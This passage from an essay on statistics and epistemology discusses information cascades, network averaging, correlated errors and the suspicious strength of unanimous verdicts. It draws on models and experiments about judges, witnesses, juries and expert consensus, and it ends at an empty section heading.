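A count of votes is very misleading here. If the first judge says yes, the second says no, and the next 98 all say yes, the vote is 99 to 1. The margin rule would treat that as 98 independent votes, but the odds are still 3.05.

The figure of 1.3 depends on the assumption that torn judges flip a coin. If they always trust their own evidence instead, a line of agreement is worth exactly two independent judges and is right 84% of the time. If they always defer to the earlier judges, it is worth one.

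*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which people follow those who chose before them. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels the first person's, so she relies on the 51% chance and chooses A. Everyone else does the same, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better.

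If the second person had always trusted her own information, the third would have learned from her choice and gone to B, as would everybody after him. By joining in, she harms the others but loses nothing herself. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality". In the coin-toss model, a judge who joins a cascade is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she relies on her own evidence.

### Yes or no is too little to say

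Cascades arise because a yes reveals little about the evidence behind it. If the judges gave probabilities instead, the second would say 84% if his evidence agreed with the first judge's and 50% if it didn't. Everyone could work out what he had seen, and the third judge's evidence would count as much as the first's. Banerjee makes a similar point about people who take turns guessing a number. Each guess reveals the guesser's information, so the guesses converge on the truth. Asking experts for probabilities protects against this kind of cascade, but only if they report their honest estimates and don't round them to the prevailing view in their field.

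Banerjee's model has a line of options, only one of which is correct. Some people have a lead, which may be false, and the rest have none. Anyone without a lead copies somebody else, and once two people have chosen the same option, even a person whose lead points to an option nobody has chosen will join them. If half the people have leads and half the leads are correct, Banerjee's formula gives a one in three chance that nobody finds the correct option, however many people try. If they couldn't see each other's choices, somebody in a large group would almost certainly find it.

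He also considers an extra reward for being the first to choose correctly, which he suggests exists in academic research. This reward makes people more willing to act on their own information, but they still follow a large enough crowd.

### What breaks a cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. In the coin-toss model, a follower whose own evidence favours no puts the odds of yes at only 1.31 to 1. A public report against the claim will change her verdict to no, even if such reports are right just 57% of the time. Her verdict then depends on her own evidence again, even if a million people said yes before her.

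Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how much occasional public reports help when each report, like each judge's private evidence, is right 75% of the time. Without public reports, 81% of groups are in a correct cascade by the thousandth judge. An average of one report per thousand judges raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. They also prove that a weak report released before anyone has spoken can leave some people worse off, because it can make the first verdict less informative.

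A better-informed judge can also break a cascade. Someone whose evidence is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 4, which outweighs the line's 3.05, so she says what her own evidence favours. If she agrees with the line, the odds rise to about 12. If she disagrees, the odds slightly favour the other answer, and the next judge has to rely on his own evidence.

A judge who is right 80% of the time does much less good by speaking first, because everyone would then follow her and the whole panel would be right only 80% of the time. Even a small difference in the first speaker's accuracy matters. If she is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the second judge always defers to her, and a unanimous panel is 71% likely to be right. If she is right 69% of the time, he trusts his own evidence, and when he agrees with her they are 84% likely to be right. It may therefore be better for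 the least informed to speak first, but Bikhchandani and colleagues see no reason why a group would naturally settle on that order. People with good information have less to gain by waiting, so they will tend to speak early.

Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few judges from seeing one another's verdicts. If the first eleven vote in private, later judges can use their count, which is much more reliable than a cascade. The disadvantage is that each of the eleven is right only 70% of the time, and some could have done better by following earlier judges. An open letter lacks this privacy when people read the names above theirs before signing.

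### Echoes

In cascade models, everyone knows that a follower's verdict adds no information. Laboratory experiments have tested how well people understand this, and another group of models assumes that they don't. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term "persuasion bias" for people's failure to allow for repetition in what they hear. When people have this bias, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is.

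For example, a hundred engineers estimate how many weeks a tunnel will take. One of them, Petra, talks to all the others, who talk only to her. In each round, everyone adopts the average of their own estimate and those they hear. The tunnel will actually take 50 weeks. Petra's first estimate is 60, and the others' first estimates average exactly 50.

| Round | Petra's estimate | Average of the other 99 |
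|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 50.1 | 55 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 52.6 |
| Eventually | 53.4 | 53.4 |

After one round Petra has heard every original estimate, and 50.1 is the best anyone can do. The others should adopt it and stop. Instead each of them moves only halfway towards it, while Petra averages in their 99 opinions. Half of each opinion comes from her own original estimate, so she mistakes her own error for the view of 99 colleagues.

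In a network like this one, a person's share of the final opinion is proportional to the number of estimates they average, including their own. Petra's share is 100/298, or 34%, and each of the others has 0.7%. If the original errors were independent and typically 10 weeks, the final consensus is typically off by 3.4 weeks, whereas a simple average of the original estimates would be off by 1 week. The consensus of the hundred engineers is as accurate as a simple average of 8.5 independent estimates, and with a million engineers that number would still be below 9.

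In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) study such groups, in which people start with independent information and repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. They prove that, as the group grows, all opinions converge to the truth if and only if the most influential person's share of the total influence shrinks to zero. Petra's group doesn't meet this condition, because her share never falls below a third.

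Repetition distorts the consensus only when some people's opinions are repeated more than others'. If every engineer talked to the same number of colleagues, each opinion would be repeated equally often, and the group would end up at the simple average of its original estimates. Golub and Jackson find that prominent groups, not just prominent individuals, can keep a society from the truth. They also find that how fast people reach consensus is unrelated to whether it is correct, so quick agreement does not show that a group has avoided the problem.

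Most people start with no opinion on a new subject. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* extends the averaging model to this case. In the extended model, a person's influence is roughly proportional to the share of uninformed people who first hear about the subject through her, with well-connected people counting for more in that share. Someone who introduces half a profession to a question could therefore have about half the influence on the profession's eventual answer, even if she knows no more than the few others who had a view at the start.

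DeMarzo and colleagues also find that persuasion bias makes opinions on many separate issues line up along a single left-right spectrum. If so, when two experts agree on ten questions, an onlooker may have far fewer than ten separate reasons to trust them.

### Majorities in social networks

*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) studies yes-or-no votes rather than the gradually adjusted estimates of averaging models. The electorate contains a few leaders who never change their minds, some right and some wrong, and many free voters who have no lasting opinion of their own. At each step, a randomly chosen free voter either keeps her current view or copies that of a randomly chosen leader or other free voter. The vote takes place after many such steps.

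If three leaders are right and two are wrong, each free voter is right 60% of the time. Braha and de Aguiar prove that the majority of a very large electorate does better than this but is not certain to be right. Their formula gives the majority a 69% chance of being right with three leaders against two, and a 92% chance with 30 against 20. At 300 against 200, the majority is almost certain to be right. With more leaders, voters copy each other less and behave more like Condorcet's independent judges.

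Braha and de Aguiar's next paper, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), adds contrarian reactions, in which a voter hears an opinion and adopts the opposite. If most leaders are right and voters copy more often than they contradict, the majority is still more reliable than a single voter, but less reliable than if the voters had listened only to the leaders and never to each other. The results below are for three leaders against two, with contrarian reactions 5% of the time.

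| Free voters | One voter is right | Majority is right | Majority is right if voters hear only leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 53% | 59% | 97% |
| 1,001 | 50.4% | 53.5% | nearly 100% |
| 10,001 | 50.04% | 51% | nearly 100% |

As the number of free voters grows, the majority's accuracy falls towards that of a coin toss for any fixed rate of contrarian reactions, however small. All the information comes from the leaders, and it reaches most voters through a chain of copying. The average chain has 21 links with 101 free voters and 201 links with 1,001. If 5% of links reverse the message, hardly any of the information survives a long chain. Without contrarian reactions, the message arrives intact, but many voters receive it from the same leader.

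The collapse depends on keeping the number of leaders at five while the electorate grows. If the number of leaders grew in proportion to the number of voters, a large majority would be almost certain to be right under the same formulas. The model also gives free voters no evidence of their own, so it describes an uninformed public better than a panel of experts.

All these proofs assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Braha and de Aguiar used an approximation for random networks and simulations for more structured ones, with 501 free voters who had about eight contacts each. Networks with a few highly connected hubs produced more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities than random networks. Rings, where people talk only to those near them, did better than random networks. So did rings with a few long-distance links, though their advantage shrank as the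 share of such links rose from 1% to 20%. In the cases they compared, the majority on each kind of network was more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than a majority of voters who never talked to one another.

Proofs about structured networks exist for a different rule, in which people start with independent opinions and repeatedly adopt the majority view among their neighbours. According to Braha and de Aguiar, Mossel and colleagues showed in 2014 that a large group's final vote is then almost certain to be right if the network is symmetric enough. Mossel and colleagues also constructed networks on which the chance of a wrong result does not approach zero as the group grows.

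## When unanimity should lower confidence

In a cascade, the thousandth person to agree adds no evidence for or against the claim. But *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes cases in which one more agreeing verdict should make an onlooker less confident. The cause is a hidden failure, an unnoticed fault that pushes all the judges towards the same verdict whatever the truth.

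### Twenty-three tests on one pot

The paper's main example is a Roman clay pot dug up in Britain. It is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it gives the right answer 70% of the time. But one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element to its clay. These treated pots test positive 90% of the time, and only half of them are British.

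After n positive results and no negative ones, the odds that the pot is British are

(0.99 × 0.7^n + 0.01 × 0.9^n) / (0.99 × 0.3^n + 0.01 × 0.9^n)

| Positive results in a row | Probability that the pot is British | Probability that its clay was treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2% |
| 3 | 91% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 7% |
| 10 | 90% | 20% |
| 15 | 77% | 47% |
| 23 | 57% | 87% |

The first few positives mainly rule out an ordinary Italian pot, which would have to give a false positive every time, and by the fifth that possibility has almost gone. Each further positive still favours a treated pot over an ordinary British one by 9 to 7. A treated pot is as likely to be Italian as British, so confidence that the pot is British falls back towards the 50% it started from.

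A few negative results would restore it. The next table is for 23 tests on the same pot.

| Positive results out of 23 | Probability that the pot is British |
|---|---|
| 12 | 70% |
| 16 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 21 | 85% |
| 22 | 69% |
| 23 | 57% |

Twenty-three positives are weaker evidence than 12 positives and 11 negatives. The most convincing result is 16 positives out of 23, almost exactly the 70% expected from an ordinary British pot.

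A hidden failure can also limit confidence without ever reducing it. Cryptographers use the Rabin-Miller test to check whether a number is prime. Each round accepts every prime and rejects any other number at least 75% of the time, so a non-prime number should pass 64 rounds with a probability of at most 2^−128. But computer memory sometimes flips a bit by itself. Gunn and colleagues assume that one particular flip would make the program accept everything, and estimate the chance of that flip within a month at about 2.6 in 10 trillion. After about 21 rounds, the flip is a larger risk than the test's own error, so further rounds barely help.

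Repeated acceptances by a primality test don't lower confidence that a number is prime, because a working test would also accept a prime every time. Confidence falls only if agreement is more likely when the judges have failed than when they are working and the claim is true. For the treated pots, those figures are 90% and 70%, so confidence falls.

### Thirteen witnesses

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. In experiments with simulated crimes, witnesses failed to pick out the perpetrator 48% of the time. When he was absent, 80% of them still picked somebody, so about 13% of witnesses would pick an innocent suspect in a fair line-up of six. The researchers then assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. This could happen if the suspect looks conspicuous or the police steer witnesses towards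 him.

If guilt is 50% likely before the line-up, its probability peaks at 94% after three witnesses have all picked the suspect. It then falls to 88% after five witnesses, 59% after ten, and 52% after thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten matching identifications are slightly weaker evidence than three.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, didn't believe a news report's claim that the chance of unanimous witnesses being right falls as their number grows, until it is no better than a random guess. He suspected that this conclusion depended heavily on an independence assumption, and complained that the paper contained no data on real line-ups. The witnesses' error rates do come from experiments, but the 1% and the 90% are assumptions.

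His suspicion is correct. The model assumes that witnesses at a fair line-up err independently. Suppose instead that in half of all crimes the witnesses had a clear view and pick a guilty suspect 90% of the time, while in the other half they saw little and pick him 14% of the time. On average they still pick him 52% of the time, as in the experiments. But ten matching identifications are no longer suspicious, because ten witnesses with a clear view will all pick a guilty man about a third of the time. Those ten identifications now make guilt 98% likely, rather than 59%, and further identifications never lower that probability.

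Identifications from a biased line-up carry no information in this model, so confidence returns to its level before the line-up. That level is 50% only because the calculation started there, so "no better than a random guess" is also misleading. If fingerprints had already made guilt 90% likely, no number of matching witnesses could lower it below 90%.

The model also assumes that failures are unrelated to the truth, and Gunn and colleagues discuss what happens when they are related. Confidence eventually settles at the share of failures in which the claim is true. If 80% of treated pots were British, for example, confidence would be 83% after 23 positives before settling at 80%.

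If the judges' verdicts still depend slightly on the truth during a failure, confidence falls only temporarily. Suppose treated pots test positive 90% of the time if they are British and 80% if they are Italian. Confidence then reaches 97% after seven positives, falls to 94.5% after nineteen, and then rises towards certainty.

Real line-ups probably have both features. A suspect may stand out because he alone fits the witnesses' description, and guilty suspects fit it more often than innocent ones. One reader of Gelman's post pointed out that any striking feature could mislead all the witnesses even if nobody did anything wrong. Witnesses who saw the crime should also be at least slightly more likely to pick the right man, even from a bad line-up. Thirteen matching identifications may well be weaker evidence than they look, but the figure of 52% has little support.

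### A court that acquits on a unanimous vote

Gunn and colleagues quote a passage from the Babylonian Talmud: "If the Sanhedrin unanimously find guilty, he is acquitted." The Sanhedrin was the high court of ancient Jewish law. It tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and needed a majority of at least two to convict, so a conviction required between 13 and 22 guilty votes.

Gunn and colleagues model a trial in which judges vote to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, rates estimated for modern juries. In 1% of trials, a bias makes each judge 95% likely to vote for conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. If half of all defendants are guilty, guilt is 59% likely after a unanimous vote to convict, 79% likely with one dissenter, and 95% likely with two. They warn against trusting the exact figures, partly because real judges talk to one another.

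The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule. The court must wait until the next day before passing sentence, in the hope of finding new points for the defence, but if all the judges already agree on guilt, nobody will look for them. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, likewise held that some of the judges must argue in the defendant's favour. Neither reason involves bias, though a court may well be biased if none of its judges can think of anything to say for the accused.

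In *When Consensus Acquits*, the political scientist Dewan interprets the rule that a unanimous conviction acquits the defendant as a defence against rulers who want an enemy condemned. In his model, a court controlled by the ruler always convicts unanimously, whether or not the defendant is guilty. On a free court, each judge votes independently and is right with probability p. A single vote for acquittal therefore proves that the court is free, so the other votes can be treated as independent evidence.

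If 23 judges are each right 70% of the time and 1% of courts are captured, a unanimous vote to convict makes guilt 51% likely, while a vote of 22 to 1 to convict makes it practically certain. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of guilt than the 22 to 1 vote even if only about four courts in a trillion are captured.

Such a tiny figure is suspect because it depends on the assumption that captured courts never contain a dissenter, and rulers could learn to provide one. If one captured court in ten staged a lone dissent, a vote of 22 to 1 would make guilt only 79% likely. Dewan finds that the rule holds only if staged dissent is rare enough, and argues that the Sanhedrin's procedure made it difficult. Judges had to give reasons, scribes wrote them down, and the court reconsidered the case overnight, which gave a false dissenter time to confess.

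Dewan distinguishes captured courts from cascades, although both produce long runs of agreement. In a captured court, a ruler chooses the verdict in advance, so unanimity is not evidence of guilt or innocence, and an onlooker who suspects capture should return to the estimate she held before the verdict. In a cascade, the first judges' evidence determines the verdict, which is therefore right more often than not. An onlooker who suspects a cascade should still be fairly confident in the verdict (75% in the coin-toss example).

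Whether judges are pressured to convict can also depend on whether the defendant is guilty. The rule of distrusting unanimity suits cases where it doesn't, such as when a ruler wants a particular man condemned whether or not he did it. But if judges were pressured only when the defendant was guilty, a unanimous conviction would be the strongest evidence of guilt.

Distrusting unanimity does not help when a ruler needs to control only a majority of a court. Dewan gives the example of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015. The governing party filled it with loyalists, but the remaining independent judges kept dissenting, so its split votes looked like those of a free court.

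### When the law demands unanimity

Many juries can convict only if every juror votes guilty. As Dewan recounts, Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that this requirement can lead honest jurors to convict innocent people. A juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted guilty, so he should assume they have when deciding how to vote.

Suppose twelve jurors each have private evidence that is right 70% of the time, think guilt 50% likely at the start, and want to convict if guilt is more likely than not. One juror's evidence points to innocence. If the other eleven vote according to their own evidence and all say guilty, then eleven pieces of evidence point to guilt and one to innocence. That margin of 10 makes the odds of guilt nearly 4,800 to 1, so he should vote guilty too.

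The other jurors can reason the same way, and the more they do, the less evidence their guilty votes provide. Their behaviour is stable when jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote guilty 82% of the time. The jury then convicts 52% of guilty defendants and 21% of innocent ones. A unanimous guilty verdict multiplies the odds of guilt by only 2.5, compared with 2.3 for a guilty vote from one juror who follows his evidence. With a larger jury, the factor is even closer to 2.3.

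If all twelve jurors had voted according to their evidence, unanimity would have multiplied the odds of guilt by about 26,000, but the jury would have convicted only 1.4% of the guilty. Jurors with a stricter standard of proof also do less harm. If they want to be 90% sure before they convict, the jury convicts 0.5% of innocent defendants, and its verdict multiplies the odds of guilt by 28.

Real jurors may not reason this way, and they normally talk before they vote. According to Dewan, Coughlan showed in 2000 that discussion can make honest voting stable again if jurors have similar enough standards of proof.

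Under the Sanhedrin's rule, a defendant is acquitted if all 23 judges vote to convict. If the first 22 have voted to convict and the last judge agrees with them, he therefore has to vote for acquittal to get the conviction he wants. Dewan sees this as an advantage because a free court then never releases someone it meant to convict. But it also means that a lone dissenter may have no doubts about the defendant's guilt, so his vote is evidence only that he was free to dissent.

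### Ninety-five experts out of a hundred

Scientists can conform even when no ruler or voting rule forces them to. In the early twentieth century, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Several French colleagues reported seeing them too, although N-rays do not exist. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén uses this case to argue that a large majority with a few dissenters is often stronger evidence for a theory than complete agreement.

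Dellsén imagines a layperson who knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. She thinks there is a 1% chance of what he calls groupthink, meaning that nearly all the others adopted the majority's view. Otherwise, each of the other 49 judges independently, and accepts the theory with probability 90% if it is true and 10% if it is false. The evidence for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, the evidence is only about as strong as if 86 did.

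Independent experts of this kind would seldom be unanimous, even about a true theory. All 49 would accept it only 0.6% of the time, while exactly 44 would accept it 18% of the time, about 32 times as often. They would almost never reach either total if the theory were false, so by Dellsén's condition, agreement among 95 experts is stronger evidence than agreement among 100 unless groupthink also produces 95 at least 32 times as often as 100.

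Under groupthink, unanimity should still raise confidence in the theory, though it can do so much less than near-unanimity. Suppose groupthink leads all 100 experts to agree one time in five and exactly 95 to agree one time in twenty. Learning that all 100 agree then multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 3.8, while learning that 95 agree multiplies them by 367. Both factors are in addition to the evidence from the original majority, because groupthink, as Dellsén describes it, cancels only the evidence from experts who joined later.

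The argument doesn't apply to questions that experts would hardly ever get wrong. Dellsén gives two examples, that the Earth is roughly round and that bacteria cause tuberculosis. If each expert has a 99.9% chance of accepting a true claim, there is a 95% chance that all 49 will accept it, and five dissenters would be a reason to worry. He adds that tuberculosis was a harder question before researchers could isolate the bacterium and see it under a microscope. The argument also fails if the layperson knows something important that the experts have missed.

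Shared evidence also weakens the inference from unanimity to conformity. The figure of 32 assumes that experts who think for themselves also err independently, like the witnesses in the line-up model. But if a single clear experiment has convinced nearly everyone, all 100 experts may agree without anyone having conformed.

Dellsén applies the argument to climate change. In a 2013 survey of research abstracts, 97.1% of those that took a position on human-caused warming endorsed it, 1.9% rejected it and 1.0% were uncertain. He thinks this split is plausibly stronger evidence than 100% agreement would have been. He also thinks campaigners who find and promote a few sceptical scientists should, if anything, make laypeople more confident in the majority view.

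Dissent in a field may not show that its experts formed their views independently. It is evidence of independence only if it would be rarer in a field where everyone conformed. A campaign with enough money can probably find a few contrarians in any large field, so their existence is weak evidence of how the other experts formed their views. Similarly, a captured court could put a dissenter on show without its other judges being independent. The contrarians' existence is therefore little reason to trust the majority, though it is no reason to doubt it.

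### Skilled judges or a broken test

I have assumed so far that the onlooker knows how accurate the judges are when nothing has gone wrong. If she doesn't know this, unanimity may be a sign of skill, as it is for Romeijn and Atkinson's onlooker, who learns about the judges' competence from their votes.

Their model leaves out hidden failures, but it can be combined with the pot model. Suppose the onlooker knows nothing about the test except that it is right at least half the time, and again allows for a 1% chance of treated clay.

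| Positive results out of 23 | Accuracy known to be 70% | Accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 69% | 97% |
| 23 | 57% | 99% |

If the test's accuracy is unknown, 23 positives most likely mean that the test is very good, and each positive result raises confidence. The 23 results should therefore reassure someone who has never used the laboratory, even though they should alarm someone who knows its record.

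With a more extreme failure, confidence would fall again, though by less. If treated pots always tested positive, confidence would peak at 96% after six positives and drop to 90% after 23. A long enough run of positives would then look more like a fault, however good the test might be.

### Missing dissent

A single unanimous vote rarely settles whether judges are skilled or dependent. A record of many votes is more useful, because competent but imperfect judges should disagree at a predictable rate. Sasahara and colleagues say that a panel visibly splits when at least two judges are on each side. For K independent judges who are each right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of this is

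1 − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q)

If 14 independent judges are each right 70% of the time, at least two should dissent from the majority on 95% of questions. Even with 20 independent judges who are each right 90% of the time, this should happen on 61% of questions, although the majority is almost never wrong. In simulations of panels with correlated errors, Sasahara and colleagues found fewer splits than this. They call the shortfall a "dissent deficit" if it remains after allowing for chance and for explanations other than dependence.

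The most important of these is that some questions are easier than others. Suppose the 14 judges are right 89% of the time on half the questions and 51% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 70%, and they are independent on every question, but they visibly split only 73% of the time. Anyone who compared this with the expected 95% would wrongly conclude that the judges were copying one another or making the same mistakes.

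Differences in skill can also make visible splits less common. A panel of thirteen judges who are always right and one who is always wrong never visibly splits, because there is only ever one dissenter. Fourteen equally skilled, independent judges with the same average accuracy would visibly split 26% of the time. But unequal skill cannot explain why a panel is unanimous too often, because for a given average accuracy, independent judges are most often unanimous when they are equally skilled.

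If judges dissent less often than independent judges would, that is evidence of dependence, but the size of the shortfall alone does not show how strong the dependence is. Sasahara and colleagues note that positive correlation between pairs of judges does not by itself guarantee fewer splits. To measure the shortfall, an onlooker needs many questions with known answers. Without them, she can't tell how accurate the judges are, or whether they agreed because the questions were easy.

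## Experiments on how people treat dependent opinions

In the laboratory, experimenters can choose the true answer, control who hears what, and compare people's conclusions with those implied by Bayes' rule. Outside the laboratory, observers rarely know which experts were right or who influenced whom.

### Cascades with urns

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether people form the cascades that the theory predicts. Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held one light and two dark. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn, heard the earlier guesses and then guessed aloud, earning money if correct. A guess based only on the participant's own ball would be right two-thirds of the time.

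If the first two people both guess urn A, the third should guess A whatever her own ball shows. In the simplest version of the experiment, such cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible. Some settled on the wrong urn. This is expected, since two matching guesses are right only 80% of the time if people whose evidence is evenly split follow their own ball.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that participants joined cascades for the right reasons. When two people have guessed A, the next ball will favour A 60% of the time, so a person who looks only at her own ball will usually guess A too and seem to join the cascade. In their own experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than Bayes' rule did.

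Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind and found the same stubbornness. The average participant went against her own information only if the odds that it was misleading were better than 2 to 1, although anything better than even should have been enough. Sticking with her own information too often costs her money, but it means her guess still reveals something about her ball. A long run of agreement among such participants is therefore stronger evidence than a cascade among perfectly rational judges.

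### Counting one source four times

People who trust themselves too much in a cascade may still trust repeated reports too much. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this with a task that made clear how the reports were related. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more if they were accurate. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality.

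One group of participants saw all four estimates. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. The other group saw A's estimate of 12 and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D, which were 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out from these that B, C and D had estimated 9, 10 and 0. Both groups therefore had the same information and should have given the same answer.

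Someone who averages the four messages in the second group gets 9.88. This average gives A 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%, and is only as precise as an average of 2.3 independent estimates. Enke and Zimmermann call this mistake correlation neglect. They scored it from 0, for participants who gave the best answer, to 1, for those who took the messages at face value.

| What participants saw | Participants | Median neglect |
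|---|---|---|
| Four independent estimates | 47 | 0.05 |
| A's estimate and three averages that included it | 47 | 0.68 |
| The same, with three times the stakes | 47 | 0.65 |
| A simpler version with two messages | 47 | 0.00 |
| More messages, but no harder arithmetic than with two | 47 | 0.25 |
| Both the independent and the overlapping messages | 47 | 0.02 |

A participant with a neglect of 0.68 gives A about half the total weight. The participants had all passed a test in which they calculated such averages, so they knew how the messages were produced. Most could also do the necessary arithmetic, since neglect nearly vanished when they saw both kinds of message. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that the main difficulty is noticing the overlap and realizing that it can be undone.

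Some participants corrected for the overlap almost perfectly, while many others simply averaged the messages. In the online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report that answers did not improve over the ten rounds. Participants got no feedback between rounds, but feedback might not have taught them much, because in four of the ten rounds the naive average was, by chance, closer to the true number than the best estimate from the messages. Neglect also persisted in an experimental asset market with 144 traders who saw overlapping messages, where the median was 0.69.

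### Four articles and one economist

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, used material closer to everyday reading. They showed 240 American adults invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. A third of the participants read four positive articles, each citing a different expert, and one negative article. Another third read the same five articles, except that the four positive ones all cited the same expert. The rest read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

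With one article on each side, the average rating was about 57. Four articles raised it by 15 points when they cited four experts and by 13 when they all cited the same one. The 2-point difference was well within the range of chance. The pattern was the same among participants who could later identify every source correctly, so overlooking the names does not explain it.

Participants may have assumed that journalists check their sources, so in a second experiment Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with essays about a proposed Swedish tax, written by students who could not have verified the claims. They also ensured that four essays together contained no more facts than one. In a third experiment, they returned to the Japanese economy but asked participants to identify the sources before giving their ratings.

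| Experiment | Gain from four reports citing four sources | Gain from four reports citing one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays | 12 points | 11 points |
| News articles, sources identified first | 14 points | 11 points |

Each experiment had 240 participants, too few to rule out a modest discount for the shared source. Pooling the three gives a difference of about 2 points, with a margin of error of 3 or 4, so people may have taken off as much as 5 points from an average gain of nearly 14. If the repetitions were worthless, they should have taken off the whole gain.

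People made this mistake even just after saying that several independent sources are more believable than one repeated source. But they did discount repetition when the claim was about something a person could witness directly. They apparently understand that three people who heard about an accident from the same bystander provide only one witness's evidence, but don't apply the same reasoning to economic forecasts.

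In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real-world claims after reading mock social media posts. The posters disagreed, agreed independently, or agreed while relying on shared sources. Almost all participants moved towards the consensus when there was one, and many changed sides.

### Were the participants wrong?

Enke and Zimmermann's participants who averaged the messages were clearly wrong, because the computer was programmed to pass on A's estimate regardless of its accuracy. But if four journalists independently choose to quote the same economist in their news articles, she may be the best economist to ask. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge this explanation for the results of their first experiment, and Coady gave the same reason for not dismissing followers.

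Suppose the journalists are as careful as the follower described earlier, who follows 80% of real experts and 20% of charlatans, and the reader starts undecided. If four journalists quote one economist who says yes, and a fifth quotes another who says no, there is a 66% probability that the answer is yes. If the four who write yes each quote a different, independent economist, the probability is 99%. Careful journalists repeating one economist's view therefore justify some extra confidence in it, but much less than four independent economists would.

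The four economists may not be independent. If they all used the same government statistics, quoting four of them adds little to quoting one. Participants who suspected this would have been right to give similar ratings, and any mistake they made would not have been in how they treated repetition.

Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested this explanation in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022). In four experiments, they found the illusion when it was unclear whether the original sources were independent. When they made the independence obvious, people found a claim with several independent sources more believable than one with a single repeated source. So at least part of the illusion comes from people doubting that the separate sources are independent, rather than from trusting the repeated one too much.

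In *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (2018), Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum had already found that people handle dependence between informants better than the illusion suggests. They compared people's judgements in three experiments with those of a Bayesian model. People responded to several kinds of dependence, including shared information, instead of just following the majority.

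These results are compatible with Enke and Zimmermann's. People can discount for dependence when it is simple and prominent, but often fail to when they have to work it out. The right discount in the experiments with articles is harder to determine, because participants weren't told how reliable the economists were. A rating of agreement also isn't exactly a probability. But if the economists were independent and each was right 70% of the time, an undecided reader who saw four agree and one disagree should have become 93% confident in the majority view. The average rating was only about 72. By that standard, participants gave too little weight to real consensus as well as too much to repetition.

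### Investigators with the same training

Suppose two fire investigators trained at the same school. The school is equally likely to be good, with graduates who are right 90% of the time, or useless, with graduates who are right half the time. If both investigators blame arson, someone who started undecided should be 80% confident. If they trained at different schools of this kind, she should be 84% confident.

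With a difference this small, people who are merely imprecise could easily seem to ignore shared training. With five investigators, the figures are 95% and 99%. That gap is small in percentage points, but it means a mistake is more than three times as likely when the investigators share a school.

Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, combined three kinds of dependence in one experiment. They asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire that was 50% likely to be arson. An experienced investigator, Eric, blamed arson after examining an oily rag. Participants could then choose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who hadn't. Depending on the version, Robert and Jimmy worked for Eric's company or for other companies, examined the same evidence or different evidence, and agreed or disagreed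 with him.

Most participants preferred to hear from Jimmy, especially when both men worked for Eric's company and examined the same rag. When the two men came from different companies and examined different evidence, participants more often said their reports would be equally valuable. This makes sense if those differences already seemed to make the reports independent enough.

But participants changed their estimates of arson by about the same amount after reading either man's report. They preferred one man as a source yet did not give his opinion more weight, much like the participants who had endorsed independent sources and then ignored whether sources were independent.

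Two features of the design limit what this result can show. If Robert disagrees with Eric after reading Eric's report, his dissent can be as informative as Jimmy's, as with the judge who copies a colleague half the time. Independence should therefore have made a clear difference only in the versions where the investigators agreed. Every participant also read both reports and had to judge the second as if they had not seen the first.

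The experiment's materials may also have contained a mistake. In the paper's sample text for Jimmy's report, he has seen Eric's report, but the comparison depends on his not having seen it. A misprint in the paper alone wouldn't matter, but if participants read those words, equal changes in their estimates would be correct. The finding is suggestive, and the experiment would be worth repeating with separate groups for Robert and Jimmy.

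### Too many good reviews

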